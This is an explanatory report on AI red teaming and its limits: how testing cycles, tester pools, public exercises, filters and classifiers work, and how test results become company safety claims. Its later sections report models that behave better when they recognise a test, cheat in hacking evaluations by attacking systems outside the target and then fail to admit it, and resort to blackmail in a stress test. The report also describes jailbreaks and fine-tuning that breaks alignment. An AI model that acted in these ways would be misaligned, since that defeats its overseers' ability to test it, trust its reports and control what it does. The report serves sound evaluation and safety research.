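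President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and counted discriminatory outputs and possible misuse among the flaws. Almost any organised search for faults fits that definition, so a company that uses the term may gain some of the reputation of a much more demanding exercise. That would fit the securitisation account well, but none of these studies measured whether the term impresses regulators or customers.

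### One cycle of testing and retraining

Suppose a developer worries that its new chatbot will give dangerous medical advice. One cycle of red teaming would go roughly like this:

1. **Choose a threat.** The developer decides what to look for. It might be as narrow as wrong doses for children or as broad as "harmful" answers.
2. **Recruit testers.** They might be employees, doctors, crowdworkers, members of the public or other language models.
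3. **Give access.** Most testers reach the model through the same kind of interface as a customer. Some get a version without its safeguards.
4. **Collect failures.** Testers write prompts, read the answers, change their approach in response and keep a record of both sides of the exchange.
5. **Score them.** A person or a program decides whether each answer breaks the developer's rules or causes harm in some other sense.
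6. **Retrain or add safeguards.** The developer uses the failures as training examples, or puts a filter around the model.
7. **Test again.** Testers check whether the old attacks still work and whether the repair has caused new problems.
8. **Report.** The developer decides what to tell its managers, the testers and the public.

Developers use red teaming because a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score, suits a general-purpose model badly. Users can type anything, nobody knows exactly what the training data contained, and the developer often can't foresee what people will use the model for. A tester can follow up on an odd answer. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

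The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It depends heavily on which attacks people try. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and 40 of those are variations on one trick. Retraining that stops only this trick cuts the rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, although the other 10 attacks still work. The rate also doesn't predict how often ordinary users will meet a harmful answer, since they aren't trying to cause one.

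Retraining can still greatly reduce harmful answers to the prompts that testers find. In the earlier example, a scoring error left the model with a 13 per cent chance of answering an unfamiliar prompt harmfully. If testers find that prompt, the developer can correct the reward model and train again from the same starting point, which reduces the chance to about 9 in 10 million. The improvement extends to other prompts only as far as the corrected reward model treats them as similar.

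Red teamers told Singh and colleagues that models have no equivalent of a definitive software patch. Developers often repair the system around the model instead. Some developers of image generators, for example, add demographic details to users' requests so that a prompt for a doctor doesn't always produce the same sort of person. The same technique led Google's Gemini to generate images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Testing again after a repair can catch new problems like this one.

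Most interviewees thought the best time for red teaming was just before release, after other assessments. Testing before release matters most for models whose parameters the developer publishes, because nobody can recall a copy once others have downloaded it. But training a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars, so developers usually respond to late findings with smaller adjustments and leave deeper changes for the next model. Before release, testers also have to imagine how people will use the product, so one auditor of algorithms wanted a second evaluation afterwards, based on what happens to real users. A developer's safety specialist said her team ran a full exercise only for major releases, because of the expense and delay.

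### Six exercises compared

Spelda and Stritecky examine red teaming under Balzacq's headings of requirements, procedures and delivery, and much of the evidence on all three comes from Feffer and colleagues. They compared six exercises that they found through public reports and news stories, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises differed as follows:

| System tested | Organiser | Testers | Rounds | Harmful examples published |
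|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | A language model | One | Some |
| An early Claude | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | One | All 38,961 attacks |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | National security experts | One | None |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Invited experts | Several | Some |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Experts | Several | None |
| Several companies' models | DEF CON, a hacker conference | Attendees | One | None at the time |

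The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security, whereas most of the others had broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Some of Microsoft's early work on Bing Chat was open-ended and explored what the underlying model could do. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and conference attendees had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task.

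Every exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed found problematic behaviour, and none led the company to withhold the model. This doesn't show that testing never stops a release, because they looked for exercises with public reports, and a company that abandoned a model might publish nothing. Companies may also have fixed the faults before release, though their reports often made this hard to check. Feffer and colleagues stress that their conclusions rest on what companies disclosed.

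The research papers varied just as much. In 42 of the 104, researchers combined manual testing with AI, for example by having a model generate the prompts. They attacked a particular part of the system in 28 papers, relied on manual testing alone in 20, and used a program that kept altering a prompt until the safeguards failed in 14. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only write prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with the training data.

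Feffer and colleagues divide risks into those whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and those nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaking private information. They found that 69 of the papers dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones, and conclude that researchers put too much effort into disputed risks. This conclusion depends on their broad definition of a disputed risk, which includes requests for bomb-making instructions because some people would accept an answer in some contexts. Anyone who considers such requests an obvious danger will find the research less misdirected than they do.

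### Requirements: who does the testing

A company's own staff know the most about how it built the model and where it is likely to fail, but that knowledge can lead them to look only for familiar kinds of failure. Feffer and colleagues add that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because they have conflicting interests, while outsiders, who might recommend it, usually can't enforce it. Military red teams face the same difficulty, since they must understand the organisation well enough to be useful and still be free to contradict it.

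Outside experts bring knowledge the company lacks. A physician who also works in machine learning told Singh and colleagues that good results on medical licensing questions don't reflect the practice of medicine, and that people who treat patients know where a model's errors would matter. Experts can also design tests that separate what a model contributes from what attackers could have found on the internet anyway, which a harmful answer alone doesn't show. For example, in 2023 the RAND Corporation had people play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some without.

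Deciding which experts to invite is difficult. Singh and colleagues distinguish knowledge of AI, knowledge of a profession and knowledge of a culture, and their interviewees disagreed on how to weigh them. One governance specialist complained that companies were recruiting people with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. An auditor took the opposite view, that computer scientists represent a chatbot's users less well than almost anyone else. Both complaints are reasonable because they concern different threats. A red team needs technical skill to find sophisticated attacks and familiarity with a regional dialect to recognise its insults.

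Crowdworkers make large exercises affordable. Anthropic told its workers to make the AI "behave badly" and let them judge what was harmful, hoping that people with varied backgrounds would notice different harms. But a large collection of attacks can cover fewer dangers than its size suggests. Anthropic reported that some workers, to finish more tasks and earn more money, wrote one template, such as a request for an insult beginning with a given letter, and changed only the letter and the target. Feffer and colleagues found that testers elsewhere who had limited time similarly returned to areas where attacks were easy, possibly leaving harder ones untested.

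A language model can write far more prompts than people can. DeepMind's automated exercise tested about ten times as many as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, and it turned up one offensive joke that appeared hundreds of times in the tested model's training data. But the program that judged the replies recognised only some kinds of offence, because DeepMind had trained it on an existing collection of offensive conversations. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that automated attacks may be less novel and creative than human ones. Most of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed saw automation as a supplement, since somebody still has to decide what to do about the results.

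### Pay and confidentiality

The crowdworkers' shortcuts made sense given how companies paid them. One security specialist said the system rewarded fast work over good work. Pay per task differs greatly between countries, and one interviewee called this a human rights issue. Testers also have to read whatever the attacks produce, and in 2024 Gillespie and colleagues raised concerns about their well-being.

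Invited experts have other problems. An academic who had tested models for several companies found the work useful because each model taught her something. She noted that she had a salary, unlike testers who depend on temporary contracts without benefits. A researcher who works on online gender-based violence said that people in her field often end up testing these systems.

Confidentiality agreements let a company show testers an unfinished model, but they can also suppress information. Some contractors told Singh and colleagues that they had chosen not to report a safety problem to the company, because they might later want to discuss it publicly and would then risk breaking the agreement. This harms the company as well as the public, since the company never hears about the problem. One policy specialist suggested that governments and foundations should help pay testers so that they wouldn't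 depend on the firms they are testing.

### The public at DEF CON

In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test models from eight developers at a DEF CON event that the White House co-hosted. The organisers gave them 21 kinds of failure to look for and awarded points as in a hacking contest. According to CSET, the challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number.

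The hacker conference attracted an unusual section of the public, but it brought in some people whom companies rarely recruit. A community college student asked about her small home town in India and received only a general answer. At a later event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, a participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia now under a reservoir, and the model couldn't answer. Neither person needed technical skill to expose the gap, because they knew about subjects that the model couldn't cover and that an engineer probably wouldn't have thought to ask about.

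Public testing also drew attention to failures that happen without an attacker. In the 2023 contest Adversarial Nibbler, participants looked for safe-looking prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. For example, a request for pictures of people eating certain foods returned racist stereotypes. A tester who acts only as an attacker could easily miss such failures, but an ordinary user may run into them by accident.

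The list of 21 failures helped make the DEF CON results comparable, but it could also limit what participants looked for. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people with a list tend to fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. The short sessions had a similar effect. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that such exercises reveal general types of harm more than they clarify the most serious threats.

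The DEF CON organisers later published a dataset of conversations that had produced harmful content, and used it for a programme in 2024 that paid people to find further problems. But participants could test only what companies had already built, which Singh and colleagues see as an imbalance of power. Members of the public could show that a model had failed, but had no say in whether the company built or released it. Singh and colleagues think the events' other main value is educational.

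### Procedures: how testers decide what counts as a failure

Many testers work from ready-made collections of prompts, so the people who compile them influence what others test. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections. Fifteen were doctoral students, one was at high school, and only three came from industry. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about what company teams do in private. They are better evidence about the public datasets, and companies were involved in 53 of the 107 datasets and repositories from which the researchers recruited interviewees.

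Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, aiming to find many different failures efficiently. The other two, who came from language research, treated it as a classification problem, in which somebody defines the harm first and then looks for answers that fit. Nineteen tested only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, which leaves out conversations in which the user hides the purpose of a request and approaches it over several turns. One study that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite found certain models 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns in English.

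People who reused a dataset usually inherited its definition of harm. One researcher built his collection mainly from requests for illegal advice, which he thought more serious than false news about celebrities. Another kept a prompt only if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it and Llama Guard, a program that screens model outputs, classed the reply as harmful, so a harm that neither program detected could not enter his dataset. Here the rules that companies write for their models shape what independent researchers test, which supports Spelda and Stritecky's description of alignment training as configuring red teaming.

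A developer's preferences influence red teaming most where testers reuse a company's categories and automated judges, and less where people use their own judgment. One interviewee, for example, removed 100 copyright prompts from an existing dataset because he disagreed with the labels. Another collected conversations from real users and sorted them into six types of risk without a predefined list. Anthropic's open-ended instructions to its crowdworkers also allowed for harms its own rules didn't cover.

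Automated judges are hard to avoid at this scale. One interviewee who ran competitions had more than two million conversations to assess. But the same judge may score the same prompt differently at different times, and some replies are hard to classify, such as one that begins with a refusal and then gives the harmful information anyway. Other replies seem more harmful than they are, as when a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with fiction that wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

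Small errors by a judge can greatly distort the results when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. The measured rate is 2.9 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent. Checking a sample by hand would reveal the problem, but only eight of the 22 reported any human evaluation, and most of those interviewed had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators.

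None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although several thought it would help. One said that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making a poisonous gas were accurate. Another wasn't sure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Independent researchers also depend on the companies whose products they study. OpenAI cut off one laboratory's access after its safety tests triggered the company's rules against harmful content.

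### Delivery: what happens to the findings

Companies published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. Secrecy can be justified because publishing a working attack on a public model may help the next attacker. That doesn't justify withholding the cost of the exercise, which companies didn't fully report for any of the six, or a list of the risks that testers knowingly left out. Customers need that list to judge whether the tests cover their own use of the model.

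Testers often learn no more than customers about whether a developer acted on their findings. One told Singh and colleagues that the developer had mentioned updating its filters and perhaps its content policy, but he never found out whether his work had changed either. Feffer and colleagues report that weaknesses mostly persisted after academics published attacks on commercial models. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers got it to reveal training data. It did so only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after notifying the company.

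Feffer and colleagues write that gestures towards red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater". Security theatre means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The criticism is aimed at using a vaguely defined test to answer every safety concern, not at red teaming itself. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, describe the existing tests as necessary but perhaps insufficient, and want red teaming to continue alongside audits and other assessments.

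Feffer and colleagues go further when they write that current public talk about red teaming does more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution. This claim is close to Spelda and Stritecky's view, but there is less evidence for it. Feffer and colleagues studied published exercises, research papers and comments sent to a US standards agency. These show that the practice is poorly defined, but not that it reassured regulators.

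People in the industry often claim less for red teaming than critics suppose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in 2023 that AI red teaming had no clear definition. A practitioner in "responsible AI" told Singh and colleagues that "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe". He said that red teaming finds a problem, and a separate measurement stage then establishes how common it is and whether the system is safe. On that view, it would be unfair to criticise red teaming for failing to guarantee safety.

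But he also said that what counts as measurement was "completely up for grabs", and other practitioners give red teaming a larger role. A safety specialist at a developer said that her company relied on it because good evaluations for generative models didn't exist yet, and that red teaming "is our evaluation to some extent". At such a company, there may be no later stage to catch what the testers missed.

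## Why passing tests does not guarantee safety

One harmful answer proves that a model can give one, but finding none in testing is less conclusive, because the prompts testers didn't try vastly outnumber the ones they did. Software engineers have faced this problem for decades, and Spelda and Stritecky take their argument about testing from a paper on ordinary software.

### Too many paths to test

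In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) ask whether testing could verify a program, meaning show that it always meets its specification. Programs contain branches, points where they do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. A path is one complete route through the branches. Each additional branch in a row doubles the number of paths, so a program with 40 branches in a row has 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, testing each path once would take almost 35 years.

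Real programs have far more than 40 branches. Symons and Horner's own example is a 1,000-line program with a branch every ten lines, which has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. At one test a second, trying them all would take about 3 trillion times the age of the universe. Even if each test took only the time light takes to travel a metre, trying them all would take about 10,000 times that age. Using many computers at once doesn't always help, because somebody has to collect the results, and because in some programs, such as large climate simulators, each step depends on everything before it.

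Engineers therefore test the most important functions, or run the program for a long time under ordinary conditions and record the errors. Symons and Horner reply that both methods reach only a tiny share of the paths, and they doubt that statistics can be used to infer the errors on the rest. *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2016) claimed that conventional statistics can characterise the errors of only the smallest programs. The 2019 paper claims only that nobody can be sure the statistics apply to every program.

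That doubt is reasonable if testers want to know how errors are spread across the paths, but it matters less if they want to know how often the program fails in one kind of use. They can then draw cases at random from that use and count the failures, much as a pollster samples voters without knowing how they make up their minds.

A guarantee is sometimes possible even when there are an enormous number of possibilities. In model checking, engineers write a precise specification and use a program to check a formal model of the system against it. They have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states this way. The method also revealed errors in a control system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes, including some that would have made the buildings less resistant.

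### How far the comparison holds

A language model performs much the same arithmetic on every prompt rather than following a long chain of yes/no branches, so how much there is to test depends on the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten items each. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

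The comparison with ordinary software is too pessimistic in one way. A program can have a fault on one path that leaves similar paths unaffected, but alignment training depends on models treating similar prompts similarly. A test of one prompt is therefore also some evidence about others like it, though how much is uncertain. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request without intending to attack the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

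The comparison is also too optimistic, because many programs give the same result for the same input every time, while chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A model that answers a prompt safely once may answer it harmfully on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safeguards, to five fairly small open models. They first took a single answer to each request, always choosing the model's most likely next word, and then took 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

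| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, so some of the increase may be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of the requests would get at least one false alarm. But Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that.

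Finally, engineers can specify exactly what a circuit should do, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so developers cannot use model checking to verify that a chatbot never gives one. They can only test the chatbot and draw the conclusions that the statistics support.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of requests of a certain kind. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound on the failure rate at the value of p for which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

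(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. With a billion comparable requests a day, that allows up to 300,000 harmful answers daily. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests.

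*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but red-teaming tests often aren't. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are really 100 templates with 100 small variations each, and the variations of a template always succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 3 in 100. After training the model on the prompts it failed, the developer also needs new prompts to apply the rule again, because a clean result on the old ones would mainly show that the training worked on them.

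### When use differs from the tests

The bound covers only requests like those in the tests. Ordinary use changes as customers find new purposes for a product, and a developer can partly keep up by sampling recent requests. Attackers are harder to allow for because they look for prompts that produce harmful answers. Suppose one prompt in 10 million does so. Ordinary users would hardly ever type it, and a random sample of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds it can make it much more common by using it repeatedly and posting it online.

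Tests can also be harsher than ordinary use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, sometimes switches off a developer's filters and gives the model internet access to find out how well it can hack. It acknowledges that the public doesn't get models in this form. In an Anthropic study, researchers closed off a model's other options until blackmail looked like the best way to reach its goal. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, emphasised that the finding came from stress-testing and "doesn't represent normal usage", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

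The model may also change after the tests. Some companies let customers train a model further, and anyone can do so with a model whose parameters are public. Spelda and Stritecky cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's alignment, and that even harmless examples could weaken it. Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that further training won't restore it. Qi and colleagues tested two prominent methods for doing this and found that small changes to the training or evaluation set-up could defeat them. A developer's results therefore apply only to the version it tested, and a customer who trains the model further needs new tests.

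### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The models were less likely to break rules covertly when they took the situation to be a test.

Passing safety tests could be much weaker evidence of safety if a model recognises even some of the tests. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of them and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 10,000 tests, only the 1,000 it didn't recognise are evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound. Testers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognises, and its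 written reasoning doesn't always reveal when it has recognised one.

Models also cheat, which means reaching a goal by means that the rules forbid or that lie outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reviewed tests in which a model had to find a string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI studied five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1 per cent. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some attempts.

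In one test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation system by writing code and running it on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

When asked about their conduct, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI reads the transcripts itself before publishing capability results, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected those results. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, but expects their cheating to become harder to detect.

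A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Cheating on a hacking test instead makes a model look more capable than it is. Overestimating a dangerous capability could make a developer more careful, but cheating also shows that the model will cross limits people have set for it, which is itself a safety problem.

### The formal limits of filters

Developers can supplement the model's training with a filter, a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. A perfect filter would make the model's remaining failures harmless, at least in text, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can be perfect.

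Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Chatbots can write programs, so no filter could correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless.

The second argument applies to answers in general, provided the model can encode any text on request and the user can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues count an encoded harmful text as harmful. For any harmless-looking text, some code would produce it from a harmful one, so a filter that checks only the answer, with no information about which codes the user knows, can't establish with certainty that any text is harmless. To be consistent, it would have to block everything or nothing.

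These proofs rule out less than they may seem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't technically apply to real computers. The second proof assumes that a model can correctly follow any instructions for encoding text, which existing models may not be able to do. It also sets a very strict standard, under which a filter would have to block a weather forecast because two people might have agreed to use it as code for something else.

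A practical filter only needs to be right often enough to be useful, and neither proof limits how often a filter can be right. A filter that misses one harmful answer in a billion is imperfect, but most developers would gladly use it. Spelda and Stritecky write that filtering "cannot be used to fix the non-robustness of LLM alignment". That is correct if fixing it means removing every failure, but a filter can still remove most of them. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating the problem as computer security specialists treat other unsolvable problems, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

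Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit. A filter has to use less compute than the model it guards, since otherwise the developer could use the filter as the model. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, they show that someone could build a model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also show that the same problem can arise when filtering the model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

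They admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but note that in cryptography, weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, including the theft of over $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any commercial model resembles those in the proofs. They conclude that filters working entirely from outside a model won't be enough, which doesn't rule out filters that use its internal signals.

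### How well classifiers work

The best evidence for practical filters comes from Anthropic, which sells models guarded by them. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers, which are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Developers write rules about what to permit and forbid, and a language model generates training examples from them. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

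Anthropic wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, strategies that get around the safeguards on nearly all requests in a field. It concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reasoning that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers at full detail.

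A second version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computing power. These increases were modest, but the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, which refused far more ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that strong protection is possible and that protection with modest drawbacks is possible, but weaker evidence that one system achieved both.

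The next version filled much of that gap. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with classifiers that read an answer together with its prompt. A classifier that needs very little compute screens all traffic using signals from inside the guarded model, and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of human testing nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. At a billion requests a day, that rate would still mean 500,000 flagged requests, many of which could be harmless.

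Some comparisons between the versions are stronger than others. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older type of system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the first version that read prompt and answer together, about half the rate. At the older system's rate, testers would expect to find about four in 226,000 queries, and by chance alone they would find two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The later tests are more convincing because they involved more hours and had a better result.

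Cunningham and colleagues agree that no defence is perfectly robust. Expert testers outside the company's bounty programme overcame an intermediate version of the system, and in February 2026 AISI reported a way to overcome the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Still, most people who might misuse a chatbot could not carry out an attack that takes experts great effort, so classifiers can greatly reduce harm even if a determined attacker sometimes succeeds.

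### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have also tried to get more information from each test. The 3/n rule uses only whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer. This estimate can be informative even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

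Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has divided the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that each further tenfold increase tends to divide the exponent by roughly the same number. For the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, the exponent would be about 2.7, which is a chance of about 1 in 460. For the riskiest of 100,000, the chance would be about 1 in 60. A test that produced no harmful answers can therefore still provide evidence of serious risk at a larger scale.

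The forecasts were good enough to be useful. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the riskiest prompt, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Many of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability that it would give harmful advice in any wording.

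Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer using fewer samples. They build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample its answers, and correct for how much more likely it is than the real model to give each one. If the unsafe version answers harmfully 20 per cent of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the real model, the real model's probability of answering harmfully is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples.

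Neither method removes the main assumption of the 3/n rule. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, but a billion requests is a million times more than 1,000 test prompts. They assumed the later prompts came from the same source as the tests and that attackers didn't adapt, and they say changes in use need further study. Developers can use their method to anticipate failures that ordinary testing would miss, but they can't use it to rule out failures on unfamiliar prompts.

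### What tests do justify

Developers can fairly reply that no complex technology comes with an absolute guarantee. Aircraft and medicines sometimes fail, and people accept them when the benefits justify the risks. Symons and Horner similarly argue that ethical discussion should drop the ideal of error-free software. If no product can meet a standard, failing to meet it isn't a good reason to reject a particular product. Criticising AI companies for lacking a guarantee is therefore weak unless they claim or imply that they have one.

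However, this reply doesn't justify a safety claim unless a reader can check the claim's limits. If the 10,000 clean tests were random, independent samples of real requests for medical advice, and the model didn't recognise them as tests, the developer could report with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such requests received a harmful answer. It would have to state which version and filters it tested, when the requests were made, and how it judged the answers. The same evidence wouldn't support the claim that the model gives safe medical advice, because that also covers later versions, new kinds of request and people trying to misuse it.

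Claims about attackers cannot rest on a fixed failure rate, because attackers choose prompts to cause failures. A developer can instead report how many people tried to make the model fail, what skills and access they had, how long they spent and what they obtained. Readers can then estimate how much effort an attack would take, though a more skilled attacker may need much less.

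## How companies turn test results into public safety claims

A developer reports a model's safety tests mainly in a system card, which it publishes with the model and which also describes the safeguards and remaining risks. Few customers read the whole card, and most people learn the results from a summary or a launch announcement. Between the test and the announcement, the developer chooses a threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it and decides how to describe the results.

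### One claim, from test to sentence

Anthropic tracks how much AI is speeding up AI development because the risks of advanced models grow faster when development does. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, Anthropic wrote that the model remained far from substituting for its scientists and engineers. It added that its own measurements gave no sign that AI had lastingly doubled the speed of development.

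One way Anthropic measures acceleration in AI development is to combine its models' benchmark scores into a single index and compare how fast the index rose before and after a certain date. If it rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, development has accelerated by a factor of 1.9. The claim covers only the acceleration that AI causes, so somebody also has to estimate how much came from other sources, such as a larger staff.

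| Step | What Anthropic did | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Measured its own pace of development and had outsiders test the model | Hardly, because the measures use company data |
| Result | Found no sustained doubling due to AI | Only with access to the data |
| Threshold | Set a degree of acceleration in its safety policy | Yes, the policy is public |
| Judgement | Decided that the model is far from replacing its researchers | Partly, by using the model |
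| Wording | Reported that external tests were consistent with its finding | Only if the testers publish |

The claim was soon challenged. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

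Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. In the new system card, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times (interval 1.62 to 2.28) and still concluded that using the model did not double the pace of its research. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that 32 of 100 repeated fits had given a figure of 2 or more, so Anthropic couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold.

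The 1.88 includes acceleration from every cause, which weakens that objection. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.88, AI alone makes development about 1.7 times as fast, and the top of the interval drops to about 2.02. Anthropic could reasonably judge that the speed-up from AI was probably below 2, but it couldn't be confident, because the calculation depends on METR's 80 per cent figure, which is very uncertain.

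According to thezvi, Anthropic updated its S-1 the day after the release and stated in it that the company had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and it now expected enough from future models to meet the threshold. The September summary had covered only what the company had measured at the time.

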